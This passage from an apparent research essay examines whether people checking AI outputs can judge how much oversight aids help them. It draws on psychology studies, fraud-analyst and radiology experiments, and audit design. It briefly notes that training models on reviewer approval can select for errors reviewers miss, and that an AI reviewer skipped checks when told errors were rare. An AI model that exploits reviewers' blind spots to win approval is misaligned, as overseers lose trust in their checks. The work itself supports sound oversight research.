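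People were less accurate about their shortcuts. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported the whole combination they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing. Individual accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about self-insight did not predict it. A team therefore can't identify its most reliable raters by asking them how much insight they have into themselves.

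### From choosing a home to spotting an error

Self-insight is easier when choosing a home by taste than when checking an AI's work, for several reasons. The homes' attributes were named and listed in separate rows of a table, and the researchers told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of influences that are less explicit. A confident tone or a neat layout affects an overseer in this less explicit way, because it isn't listed as an attribute.

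People may also be less willing to recognize some influences than others. An overseer is supposed to be guided by evidence and may not like to think that a polished paragraph swayed her, whereas someone who wants a big kitchen has no reason to hide it. Morris and colleagues expect a similar problem in choices about other people, where admitting an influence can mean admitting a bias.

Having a right answer to a task doesn't in itself seem to prevent people from knowing what influenced them. Newell and Shanks describe an experiment by Lagnado and colleagues in which people learned to predict outcomes from several cues. After each prediction, they rated how much they had relied on each cue, and their ratings agreed well with the weights inferred from their predictions. An overseer might therefore know quite well how much she relied on a confidence score or a list of sources, since each is a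 separate item she can name. Her account of how a long written explanation affected her deserves more doubt.

Researchers could test whether overseers know what influenced their judgments by having them judge a hundred AI outputs while independently varying the score, the sources and the tone of the explanation. They could then compare how much weight the overseers say they gave each feature with the weight inferred from their judgments. If the two agreed for the score and the sources but not for the tone, a team would know to believe its overseers' reports only about the score and the sources.

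### Plausible causes and easy reading

An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, reported by Nisbett and Wilson, supports the third premise. Participants read about a woman applying to work at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five facts, including whether she had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants judged her, then said how each fact had affected their judgments.

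For judgments of her intelligence, the participants' reports correlated at 0.94 with the facts' real effects. For how much they liked her, how sympathetic they expected her to be and how flexible she seemed, the correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11. Other people, who had read only a brief description of each fact, guessed almost the same effects as the participants reported (correlations of 0.77 to 0.99). Both groups were probably relying on common beliefs about what influences people. Each correlation is based on only five facts, so the exact values mean little, but the contrast between intelligence and the other judgments is large.

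The result for intelligence shows a weakness in the argument, because people who infer their reasons from what seems plausible can still be right if common beliefs are right. Ratings based on plausibility are poor evidence about an oversight aid only if people are wrong about what such aids do. That is a real possibility, since it seems obvious that an explanation should help, but experiments have often found that it doesn't.

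A team can check how informative users' ratings of an aid are by also asking people who have only read a description of it to rate it. If the two groups' ratings match, the team has probably learned little from the users' ratings that it couldn't have guessed. Nisbett and Wilson suggest similar controls for studies of professional judgment.

How easy an explanation is to take in, which psychologists call its fluency, may also affect its ratings. Some experiments have found that people are slightly more likely to believe a statement when it is printed in a colour that is easy to read, and a smooth explanation could feel helpful for the same reason. But ease can't explain every rating. In *To Trust or to Think*, people rated designs that made them think first as more complex, yet did not trust or like them significantly less.

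The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to overestimate how well one understands the way something works. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, who named it in 2002, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zippers. People lowered their ratings after trying to write a step-by-step explanation. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Baer and colleagues, where over a third of the people with the worst highlighting agreed that they understood an AI they could barely predict.

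This illusion concerns how well people think they understand something, so it doesn't prove that they also overrate an aid's usefulness. But it suggests an easy precaution. Before overseers rate an aid, evaluators can ask them to write down what it helped them notice. Overseers who can't name anything may give a lower rating.

### Using an aid and being helped by it

The argument conflates what an overseer used with whether it helped her. Better self-insight would help her identify what she used, because that is a question about her own mind. But whether it helped also depends on whether her judgment was right, which she cannot learn through introspection.

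Suppose an overseer accepts or rejects 100 outputs, and an aid changes her decision on ten of them. If eight of the changes correct a mistake and two introduce one, she makes six more correct decisions than she would have without the aid. If three correct a mistake and seven introduce one, she makes four fewer. With perfect self-insight, she could report in both cases that the aid changed ten decisions. She would probably also say in both cases that it helped, because she wouldn't have changed a decision unless she thought the new one was better.

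An overseer could also know that an aid helped her without any self-insight. If someone scored her decisions with and without the aid and showed her the results, she could see the improvement even if she had no idea what caused it.

Overseers can sometimes tell from the work itself that an aid has helped them. If an aid points to a faulty step in a calculation, the overseer can redo the step and confirm the error. But if the aid marks a faulty output as correct and she accepts it, she gets no such signal. Over a day's work, she may accurately remember five errors that the aid helped her catch and not know about five others that it led her to miss. She would then rate the aid as useful even though it brought no overall gain.

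This makes Morris and colleagues' results less reassuring for oversight than they first appear. When people choose a home by taste, there is no correct answer, so knowing what they used tells them most of what they want to know. Overseers can know equally well what they used and still be wrong about whether an aid is worth having.

### Better questions

Teams can still learn more from self-reports by asking better questions. Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their opinion, then asking what it would have been if they hadn't known a certain fact. For Cornish, the difference between the two answers implied a loss of about 1.1 points among Republicans and 0.5 among Democrats. Those figures are still inaccurate, but they correctly show that he lost more support among Republicans.

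*Errata On Graham and Coppock (2021)*, which corrects some details of the original paper, reports that across 20 comparisons, answers to direct questions about change implied an effect in the opposite direction from the experimental result 12 times, while answers to the two-part question did so three times. Some of these mismatches may be due to chance, because the measured direction of a very small effect is unreliable. The two-part question for an overseer would be "Did you accept this answer?" followed by "Would you have accepted it without the explanation?"

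The timing of the questions also matters. Newell and Shanks recommend asking people about their decisions during the task, if this doesn't disturb it, or as soon as possible afterwards, and showing them the same information they had when they decided. Lagnado and colleagues questioned participants after every prediction, and this did not change their overall accuracy. With a single questionnaire at the end of a session, overseers have to remember and average dozens of different cases.

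Questions should also make people compare the aids. In *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) had people choose between homes and report how much weight they gave each attribute, both by rating its importance from 1 to 9 and by dividing 100% among all the attributes. An overseer who rates each panel separately can call all four panels on a screen very useful, but if she has to divide 100% among them, giving more to one means giving less to another. Cash and Oppenheimer also told people to report what they had used, not what they now thought was important.

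Interviews may work even better for experienced staff. Newell and Shanks cite a study in which researchers used structured interviews to draw out how each of 19 flight instructors made judgments. For 12 of them, these accounts predicted the instructor's judgments better than the inferred weights did.

Feedback can help overseers judge whether an aid was useful, but they should receive it after answering the questions about use, unlike in the pension experiment. If an overseer has already recorded what she would have decided without the aid, learning the right answer can't influence that record.

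A team with an answer key can then check both the decisions an overseer made with the aid and those she says she would have made without it. Suppose she rejects 26 of 40 faulty outputs with the aid and says she would have rejected only 20 without it, which implies a gain of six. The team could also hide the aid for another 40 faulty outputs of similar difficulty, chosen at random. If she rejects 24 of those, the real gain is probably closer to two. The team would need to do the same with sound outputs to count false alarms, and would need more cases or more overseers to be confident in the result. It could then estimate how much its overseers exaggerate the aid's benefit and adjust their answers in later tests of similar aids.

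## Whether a missing correlation shows a gap

Much of the case against self-reports depends on studies that found no correlation between ratings and behaviour, such as the prescription and eye-tracking studies by Nagendran and colleagues and Hase and Bansal's analysis of students' ratings. People may not know what helps them, or the researchers may have measured ratings, behaviour or both too roughly to detect a link that exists.

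Psychologists face the same problem with self-reports in general. Dang, King and Inzlicht (2020), in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, point out that questionnaires and behavioural tests of the same trait correlate weakly, with averages ranging from 0 to 0.20 for self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. Their two explanations have opposite implications for oversight aids. One is that the behavioural tests are too noisy, in which case we can learn little about self-reports from a missing correlation. The other is that questionnaires and tests measure different things, in which case the gap is real and better measurement won't close it.

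### How noise shrinks a correlation

A measure's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between people:

reliability = variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose overseers' scores on an error-catching test have a variance of 100. If 30 of that comes from real differences in skill and 70 from luck, such as which outputs each person happened to get, the reliability is 0.3. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

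observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose usefulness ratings have a reliability of 0.7, error-catching scores have a reliability of 0.3, and the true correlation between the two is 0.6. Researchers will then observe a correlation of about 0.27 on average, so the ratings will seem to account for less than 8% of the variation in error-catching when they really account for 36%.

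Behavioural tests often have low reliability because almost everyone shows the effect they measure to a similar degree. Such an effect is easy to reproduce in experiments but doesn't distinguish one person from another. In the Stroop task, for example, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and nearly everyone slows down when the word "red" appears in green. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, had students do several such tasks and fill in a questionnaire about impulsiveness, then repeat everything about three weeks later. The questionnaire's scales had reliabilities of 0.70 to 0.91. The reliabilities of the tasks' main scores ranged from 0 to 0.82, even though students did at least 600 trials of each task.

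How much people follow advice seems to be similarly unstable. In *Test-retest reliability of behavioral and computational measures of advice taking under volatility*, Karvelis, Hauke and colleagues (2024) had 39 people bet on 153 lotteries with help from a filmed adviser who was sometimes misleading, then repeat the task two weeks later. Test-retest reliability was below 0.5 for how often people followed the advice and 0.61 for their accuracy. Most experiments with oversight aids include far fewer cases per person.

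These figures may exaggerate the problem for a study that takes place in a single session. Someone who feels unusually trusting that day may follow more advice and also rate it more highly, which is a real link between ratings and behaviour even if the mood has passed two weeks later. But a usefulness rating is often the answer to a single question, so researchers can't assume it is as reliable as a 59-item questionnaire.

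### Why measuring improvement is harder

An aid's benefit to a person is her score with the aid minus her score without it. Such differences are especially noisy, because subtraction removes much of what the two scores have in common and combines their errors. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* gives the formula for two scores with equal variance:

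reliability of the difference = (r₁ + r₂ − 2r₁₂) / (2 − 2r₁₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores, and r₁₂ is the correlation between them. Suppose each score has a reliability of 0.7 and they correlate at 0.57, because people who are good at catching errors are good at it with or without the aid. The reliability of the difference is then 0.26 / 0.86, or about 0.30, which makes it a poor measure of improvement even though both tests are fairly good.

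Difference scores in real data can be even less reliable. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for average reaction times, but only 0.02 to 0.25 for the scores calculated by comparing them. The difference can be more reliable if the aid helps some people far more than others, because the correlation between the two scores then falls. If that correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.57, the difference would have a reliability of 0.57.

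If an aid helps everyone catch exactly five more errors, any differences between people's measured gains are noise. Their ratings of its usefulness can't correlate with their true gains, because the true gains don't vary. A researcher who looked only for that correlation would find no evidence that the aid worked, even though it helped every participant.

### What a zero can rule out

The number of participants determines which correlations an observed correlation of zero can rule out. The middle column below gives the 95% confidence interval around an observed zero, and the last column gives that interval corrected for reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

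| People in the study | Correlations compatible with an observed zero | The same, corrected for noise |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | −0.45 to +0.45 | −0.99 to +0.99 |
| 86 | −0.21 to +0.21 | −0.46 to +0.46 |
| 300 | −0.11 to +0.11 | −0.25 to +0.25 |

The first two rows use the sample sizes of the two studies of doctors. The reliability of those studies' measures is unknown, so the last column is only an illustration. With the noise it assumes, an observed correlation of zero among 19 doctors would be compatible with almost any true correlation. Among 86 doctors, it would rule out a strong correlation but not a moderate one.

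Noise also increases the number of people a study needs to detect a correlation. Under a standard formula that Karvelis and Diaconescu (2025) use in *Clarifying the reliability paradox*, a study needs about 20 people for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.6. If noise reduces that correlation to 0.27, the study needs just over 100.

The objection has limits, because noise shrinks a correlation but doesn't create one. When Hedge and colleagues corrected for noise, the correlation between two tests of how well people hold back a response rose from 0.52 to 0.90, but the correlation between another pair of measures only went from −0.01 to −0.03. Low reliability is a reason to doubt a correlation near zero, but it isn't evidence that the true correlation is strong.

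Noise also can't explain a consistent correlation in the wrong direction. *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false* reports on a questionnaire about how well people keep track of their own performance. Its reliability was good (0.86), but people with higher scores tended to be worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### When the two measure different things

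Dang and colleagues don't blame noise for everything. Some behavioural tests are reliable and still don't correlate with questionnaires, and they give three reasons:

- A test records responses to one unusual, tightly controlled situation, whereas a questionnaire asks about everyday life.
- A test measures performance, whereas a questionnaire measures people's perception of their performance.
- A test encourages people to do their best, whereas a questionnaire asks what they usually do.

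For example, people with narcissistic or psychopathic traits do about as well as others on reliable tests of empathy, but they report much less empathy on questionnaires. They seem able to empathize but not inclined to, so neither measure is wrong.

The first reason matters less for oversight aids, because participants usually rate an aid just after using it on the experiment's cases. The second reason applies fully. The third could apply to a doctor who studies every panel during an experiment but bases her rating on whether she would have time to read them on a busy ward.

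When ratings and behaviour disagree, the ratings may be the better measure. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* reports that, in low-income French schools, questionnaires predicted relevant outcomes better than a behavioural task did. This is a good reason not to assume that gaze or reading time shows an aid's true value. It is a weaker objection to counting caught errors, because catching planted errors is a sample of the work that overseers do, while a laboratory task measures a student's social skills only indirectly. The count can still mislead if the sample is too small or the planted errors are unrealistic.

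### People, cases and aids

"Do ratings correlate with performance?" can mean three things, and the answers can be completely different. Researchers can ask whether people who rate an aid more highly gain more from it, whether the same person rates it more highly in the cases where it helps her, or whether aids with higher average ratings help more.

Suppose four overseers each try three aids. Each cell gives the overseer's rating of the aid out of 7, then the number of extra errors they caught with it.

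| Overseer | Aid A | Aid B | Aid C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4, 4 | 5, 6 | 6, 8 |
| Ben | 4, 0 | 5, 2 | 6, 4 |
| Chloe | 2, 4 | 3, 6 | 4, 8 |
| Dev | 2, 0 | 3, 2 | 4, 4 |
| Average | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 5, 6 |

A study of aid B alone would find zero correlation between people's ratings and their gains. Ana and Ben both rated it 5, but one caught six extra errors and the other caught two. Chloe and Dev both rated it 3, and their gains were also six and two. Ana and Ben are just more generous raters. Across the three aids, though, average ratings correlate perfectly with average gains, and any one of the four overseers could have told the team to choose aid C.

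The opposite can happen too. Suppose the three aids work equally well, but C looks nicer and everyone gives it an extra point. If the people who gain more from each aid also rate it more highly, the correlation across people will be strong, but the ratings still won't help anyone choose an aid.

*The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024) reviewed studies of automation and found that the average correlation across people between trusting it and depending on it was quite low. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) asked people how much they trusted an AI after each of 30 decisions. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Some of this difference may arise because some doctors are more trusting than others, but it suggests that people's reported trust at a given moment can predict their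 next decision even if their general attitudes predict little.

In the lottery experiment by Karvelis and colleagues, participants as a group could similarly track changes in an adviser's helpfulness, even though the experiment's behavioural measures were mostly poor at telling individuals apart. Participants were asked several times whether the adviser was helpful, random or misleading, and they consistently reported more help in periods when the adviser was actually more helpful. They had an advantage over most overseers, however, because they found out who won each lottery.

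A team choosing between aids needs to know whether ratings and performance correlate across aids, so each aid is one data point. Hase and Bansal tested five aids. With that number, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true correlations from −0.88 to +0.88, and with ten aids the range would still be −0.63 to +0.63. When only a few aids are compared, finding the same ranking by ratings and by performance is also weak evidence of a correlation. In one of the web-agent studies, participants preferred the summaries with which they found more errors, but three summaries have only six possible rankings, so unrelated rankings would match one time in six.

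The plan experiment by Balepur and colleagues comes closest to having enough aids, and preferences in it barely beat chance. However, it tested first impressions instead of ratings given after use.

### Comparing averages instead

Some of the evidence against self-reports doesn't depend on these correlations. If researchers randomly give an aid to half of the overseers, luck will raise some scores and lower others in both groups, without favouring either. Krajcsi (2026), in *Reliability and statistical power*, explains that reliability, as defined above, directly limits correlations but not comparisons of averages. In an extreme case, the scores of a team of nearly identical reviewers would have almost no reliability, because there would be almost no real differences between them to measure. But the lack of variation would make an aid's average effect easier to detect.

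The objection therefore doesn't apply to the food experiments. Most participants found the ingredient lists more helpful than the pictures, but when the AI was wrong, they were right less often with the lists. This is true whether or not the individuals who liked the lists most also did worst with them. The objection also doesn't apply to an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues, which Nagendran and colleagues discuss. Experts reading chest X-rays were more confident when the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, but their accuracy was unchanged.

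*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* describes a gap in the other direction. As an automated adviser became more or less reliable, people's dependence on it and their performance rose or fell with it, but their reported trust did not change. In an earlier experiment, trust did change. The results may differ because people in the newer experiment had to answer before seeing the advice, which may have affected how they judged it.

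Noise still makes average effects harder to detect. Karvelis and Diaconescu show that noise shrinks the difference between randomized groups when it is expressed in standard deviations, though it doesn't bias the raw difference. With a reliability of 0.3, a true difference of 0.5 standard deviations would appear as 0.27, and a study would need about 420 people instead of 126 for an 80% chance of detecting it.

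If confidence ratings are more reliable than accuracy scores, a study may detect a rise in confidence and miss an equally large rise in accuracy. The confidence interval for accuracy shows whether a rise of that size is still plausible, which matters before concluding that the aid only made people more confident. The food experiments are more convincing because accuracy moved in the opposite direction to the ratings.

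### What a decisive study would need

A study testing whether overseers give better aids higher ratings would need about 30 aids to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. It would randomly assign each overseer to one of the aids or to no aid, and give everyone a mixture of faulty and sound outputs to judge. Before learning their scores, the overseers with an aid would rate how much it had helped them catch errors. Each aid would need enough overseers to estimate its average rating and its gain over no aid precisely, but no overseer would have to judge very many outputs.

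Researchers would need many more cases per person to find out which individuals can judge an aid's benefit to themselves. If three cases give a reliability of 0.3, the usual formula for lengthening a test predicts 0.63 with 12 cases and 0.77 with 24. Researchers could check this by comparing each person's scores on odd-numbered and even-numbered cases. In *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, redesigned tasks gave reliable individual scores in fewer than 100 trials. Those trials are quick, but 100 fact-checks at five minutes each would take more than eight hours. Spreading them over several days might help, since *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports that a stable measure of a person may require more than one session.

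A study with many cases can still give an unclear answer. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, participants made 120 decisions each, and their usability ratings correlated moderately with one of the two measures of accuracy. The calculation pooled users of two versions of the display, so some of the correlation may reflect differences between the displays rather than between the people. A decisive study would have to report the correlation for each version separately.

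The aids would also have to differ in how much they help, or the ratings would have nothing to predict. Researchers could ensure this by including some deliberately bad aids, such as explanations that highlight the wrong parts.

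## How far controlled tests carry over to real oversight

Even a large, well-designed study measures only how well overseers catch errors in a test. A team that relies on the result at work assumes that real errors are similar to the test's errors and about as common, that its staff look for them about as hard as the participants did, and that nobody has tuned the aid to the test.

### Errors with known answers

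Researchers can count a missed error only if they know about it. But oversight matters most where nobody knows the right answers, for instance when a model's output draws on knowledge its reviewers lack. To know where the errors are, researchers plant them, ask experts, or choose tasks that are hard for the overseer but not for the researchers.

For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through AI review systems. The best system caught 71. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them places where Litvak had deleted information. More deletions would probably have lowered the scores. The 71% therefore depends on Litvak's choice of errors as well as on the system, and nobody knows how that mix compares with the errors in real papers.

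Results with human reviewers can also depend heavily on the task. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that still passed the visible tests. Participants fixed the hidden defect in 8% of attempts at one task and 75% at another. An experimenter who used only one of these tasks could have concluded that oversight rarely works or that it usually does, depending on the task.

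Planting an error can also leave clues that make it easier to find. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short financial briefs, some with one wrong figure. When the wrong figure came from another company in the same brief, it appeared twice, and the reviewer caught 89% of these errors. It caught 44–67% of the other kinds. Putting several errors in one document may also affect how often reviewers find each one. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) put four errors in every test copy, so it couldn't show whether reviewers would have found each one as often if it had been the only error.

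Experts can judge real errors only when someone points them out. For *To Err Is Human* (2025), researchers examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers and confirmed 263. This showed how often the flags were right, but not how many mistakes the checker had missed. To estimate that, the researchers had to plant 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60% of them.

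Experimenters can also make a task artificially hard, as Wen and colleagues did with their three-minute limit. But an aid that helps overseers who lack time could still fail with overseers who lack the ability to do the task. A hurried reader may need only a pointer to the right paragraph, while someone who can't follow a proof gains little from being shown the faulty line.

### When errors are rare

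In many of these experiments, between a quarter and a half of the AI's outputs were wrong. At work, the share may be closer to one in a hundred.

Suppose an aid flags 80% of faulty outputs and 20% of sound ones. If half of the outputs are faulty, four out of five flags are correct. If only 1% are faulty, there are about 25 false alarms for every correct flag. Reviewers may well start ignoring the flags in that case, and a test in which errors are frequent would not reveal this.

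People also miss more errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a similar pattern among specialists. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's routine screening, which brought the share of cases with cancer to about 1%. The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the department had missed.

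The radiologists knew the laboratory session was a study, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole difference. Evans and colleagues point out that a perfect comparison is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if even a tenth of their screening patients had cancer.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on visual search consistently shows that rarity mainly makes people more reluctant to report a target, without making them much worse at recognizing one. The mammogram results fit this only partly. If the radiologists had only become more reluctant, signal-detection formulas predict that their false alarms would have fallen from 27% to about 10%. They fell to 20%, though with 50 healthy cases the difference could be chance. Wandering attention could also contribute, and *Low prevalence targets are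 primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most misses to it.

These figures may exaggerate the problem for people who check AI, because many of them never find out whether they were right. Caruso and colleagues describe evidence that rarity causes more misses when people learn the right answer after each case. In an experiment on spotting road hazards, rarity increased misses only when people got this feedback.

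Lijo varied the error rate in AI review directly, but the reviewer was also an AI. Its instructions set a penalty for each lookup and a much larger one for each missed error, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. When Lijo truthfully gave the rate as 2%, three-quarters of the reviews checked nothing. At 10% or more, every review checked every figure. When Lijo gave the rate as 3% but it was really 30%, the reviewer let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true rate. The reviewer was following the penalties in its instructions, so the experiment provides little evidence about human boredom. It shows that a reviewer who finds every error in a test may find far fewer if it believes that errors are rare.

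The programming experiment offers a hint of something similar. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The numbers are small, but a test with frequent, obvious failures may keep people more alert than ordinary work does.

### Fraud analysts under two sets of conditions

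Two studies tested the same explanations on the same three professional fraud analysts and reached different conclusions. The analysts reviewed online purchases that a model had scored as borderline. Some versions of their screen included an explanation from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter (a method for models built from decision trees). Each explanation listed the six features that had most affected the score.

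The earlier study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), tested analysts on a set of purchases, half of them fraudulent. The analysts were most accurate with the transaction data alone, when they were right 62% of the time. They were right 51% of the time when they also saw the model's score, and 57–60% when they saw an explanation too.

But only about 15% of such purchases were fraudulent in practice. With that share of fraud, the analysts' same hit and false-alarm rates would have given an accuracy of about 77% using the data alone and 80% using LIME or SHAP, which would have reversed the ranking.

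In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the test with the real fraud rate. They let analysts refer doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they would at work, and weighted each mistake by how much money it would cost the shop.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy | Revenue lost to mistakes | Average time | Sure of their decision |
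|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data | 76.6% | 9.5% | 79 s | 12% |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51 s | 24% |
| With SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67 s | 27% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 10.0% | 66 s | 33% |
| With LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 58 s | 36% |

None of the explanations improved decisions over the score alone, and together they made the analysts significantly slower. Explanations that listed random features did about as well as the real ones. LIME ranked first for accuracy and confidence but last for money, although the differences in accuracy and money could be due to chance. Accuracy is a particularly poor guide here because an analyst who approved everything would have been right about 85% of the time.

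The two studies disagree less about explanations than Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest. They describe the earlier gain from explanations as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported no significant gain in accuracy over the score alone. The effect of the score did reverse, from harmful in the first study to helpful in the second. The second study had only about 75 fraudulent purchases for each version of the screen, so it could have missed a moderate benefit from explanations.

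### Crowdworkers, experts and ordinary work

Experiments with professionals are slow and expensive. Chen and Talwalkar report that the fraud analysts had to take time from their regular jobs. So the same research group used crowdworkers and a simpler task for the paper-matching study. Kim, Chen and colleagues (*Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, 2023) gave 271 people three minutes per question to decide which of three news articles a summary described. On the hard questions, people who saw only the model's scores were right 46.6% of the time. SHAP highlights lowered this to 35.2%, while highlights of sentences similar to the summary raised it to as much as 58.6%.

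Kim and colleagues' test is strong evidence about matching summaries to articles, but weaker evidence about assigning reviewers to papers. They edited the summaries so that only one article fitted each, whereas several reviewers may suit a paper. Similar wording is also a good clue to which article a summary came from, but a suitable reviewer may have described related work in different words. The food experiments showed that results from an artificial task don't always carry over to the real one.

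Results also depend on the skill of the person checking. In the programming experiment, beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Practice can also change how much an aid helps. Quotes helped fact-checkers when they were beginners but stopped helping as they gained practice.

People may search harder once they know there are errors to find. The programmers fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second half, after seeing how their solutions had actually performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a study that tells participants to look for errors probably overestimates how many they would catch in ordinary work.

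### Measures that become targets

A test score is useful because good aids tend to score high. But when a team chooses or adjusts aids to raise the score, it also rewards anything else that raises the score, including luck. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of faulty outputs on average with each of ten aids, and the team tests each aid on 50 faulty outputs. The best score will be about 70% on average, but the winning aid would most likely score around 60% in a new test. Lijo calls this the winner's curse and recommends choosing an aid with one half of the data and measuring its performance with the other.

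An aid can score well on a controlled test by relying on a quirk in how the errors were planted, and testing it on new data won't reveal this if the new data has the same quirk. For example, if the planted errors are figures copied from elsewhere in the document, an aid that highlights duplicates can get an excellent score but would be useless against an invented figure.

Optimizing the model causes a similar problem, because training on human approval can raise approval without raising correctness. Optimization can also undermine error-catching tests. If developers keep choosing models whose outputs pass a particular group of reviewers, they will tend to keep the errors those reviewers can't see.

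### Checking oversight at work

Studying oversight where it happens makes some of these problems easier to avoid. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports on an AI checker that alerted clinicians to possible mistakes during real visits. After the clinics improved the tool and actively encouraged its use, 20% of visits with the tool ended with a serious alert unresolved, compared with 40% without it. This difference shows only that clinicians acted on the AI's objections, which could have been wrong. The stronger evidence is that clinicians also made fewer errors, with about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits.

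Logs of reviewers' decisions are harder to interpret than the results of controlled tests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with an agent less over time. A decline could mean that reviewers have become careless or that the agent has improved. Planted errors can help distinguish the two, since careless reviewers will miss more of them.

Evans and colleagues proposed their method as a routine audit, and no radiologist reported recognizing a planted case. But each radiologist saw only about eight planted cases in nine months, and on average half of those had cancer. That is enough to estimate a department's miss rate, but not an individual radiologist's.

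Planted cases can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied 290 people who looked for cancerous cells in images on a labelling app. A third of the images were checks with known answers, and participants got feedback and competed for prizes based on these checks. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images throughout. When they also appeared in 20% of the checks, people missed roughly 35–40% of them. When they appeared in half of the checks, people missed fewer and raised more false alarms.

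A team might welcome that change if misses do serious harm. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to reduce misses of rare targets. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they again led to more false alarms. But a team that uses frequent checks with feedback is no longer measuring how its reviewers would perform without them.

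In a delayed audit, a team thoroughly checks a random sample of finished work, which contains real errors about as often as they occur in practice. Ideally, the auditors don't know which reviewers had the aid. Auditing takes a lot of work when errors are rare. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of accepted outputs are faulty, auditors need to check about 300 and find no faults.

Sometimes the correct answer becomes known without an audit, as when a cardholder disputes a fraudulent charge. But cardholders don't dispute purchases that an analyst declined, so disputes can't reveal which of those purchases were legitimate. Hindsight can also distort audits. Evans and colleagues note that estimates of how many cancers radiologists miss range from 10% to 35%, depending partly on whether the auditor knows that the patient was later found to have cancer.

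### What overseers can report early

If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reviewer who checks 100 a day sees about one error a day, so it would take months to measure how well she catches them. If she doesn't understand the display, she can say so on the first day.

The fraud analysts rated the quality of the information much lower when the explanations listed random or irrelevant features, even though their performance hardly changed. In the earlier study, LIME was their least preferred method. Jesus and colleagues suggest this was probably because its explanations varied so little, with one feature appearing in about 90% of them. In interviews after the later study, analysts asked to see how the highlighted features related to past decisions, which gave the designers a specific change to try.

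Specific questions were also useful in the paper-matching study. Most people called the highlights helpful whichever kind they saw, but the SHAP group was the most likely to say there were too many. That complaint reflected a real problem, but people's answers to the same question didn't single out the automatic summaries, which did almost as much harm.

Programmers' confidence was a poor warning sign, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed a hidden defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the code were more informative. The sixteen people who caught one hidden defect and missed another rated their checking an average of 0.93 points higher for the one they caught. These ratings didn't show who was generally more thorough, so a manager could use them to choose which of a person's reviews to recheck, but not to rank the staff.

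Self-reports can also show that people have stopped using an aid, or never started. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 38% of people who had worked with explanation methods had trouble fitting them into their workflow. If an experiment puts an explanation on everyone's screen, the team can't learn from it that staff would normally close the panel. Usage logs can record this, but the team may have to ask staff why they do it. METR likewise had to ask its developers before it learned that they were withholding tasks.

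## AI systems as overseers and as stand-ins for people

A team that can't spend months testing aids on people might use AI in two ways. It can give the oversight job to an AI system, such as an auditor that questions another model and looks for hidden faults. Or it can keep people as the overseers but test its aids on an AI system that simulates a person. An experiment with an AI auditor tests the real overseer, but one with a simulated person is useful only if the simulation responds to the aid as people would.

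### An AI auditor with tools

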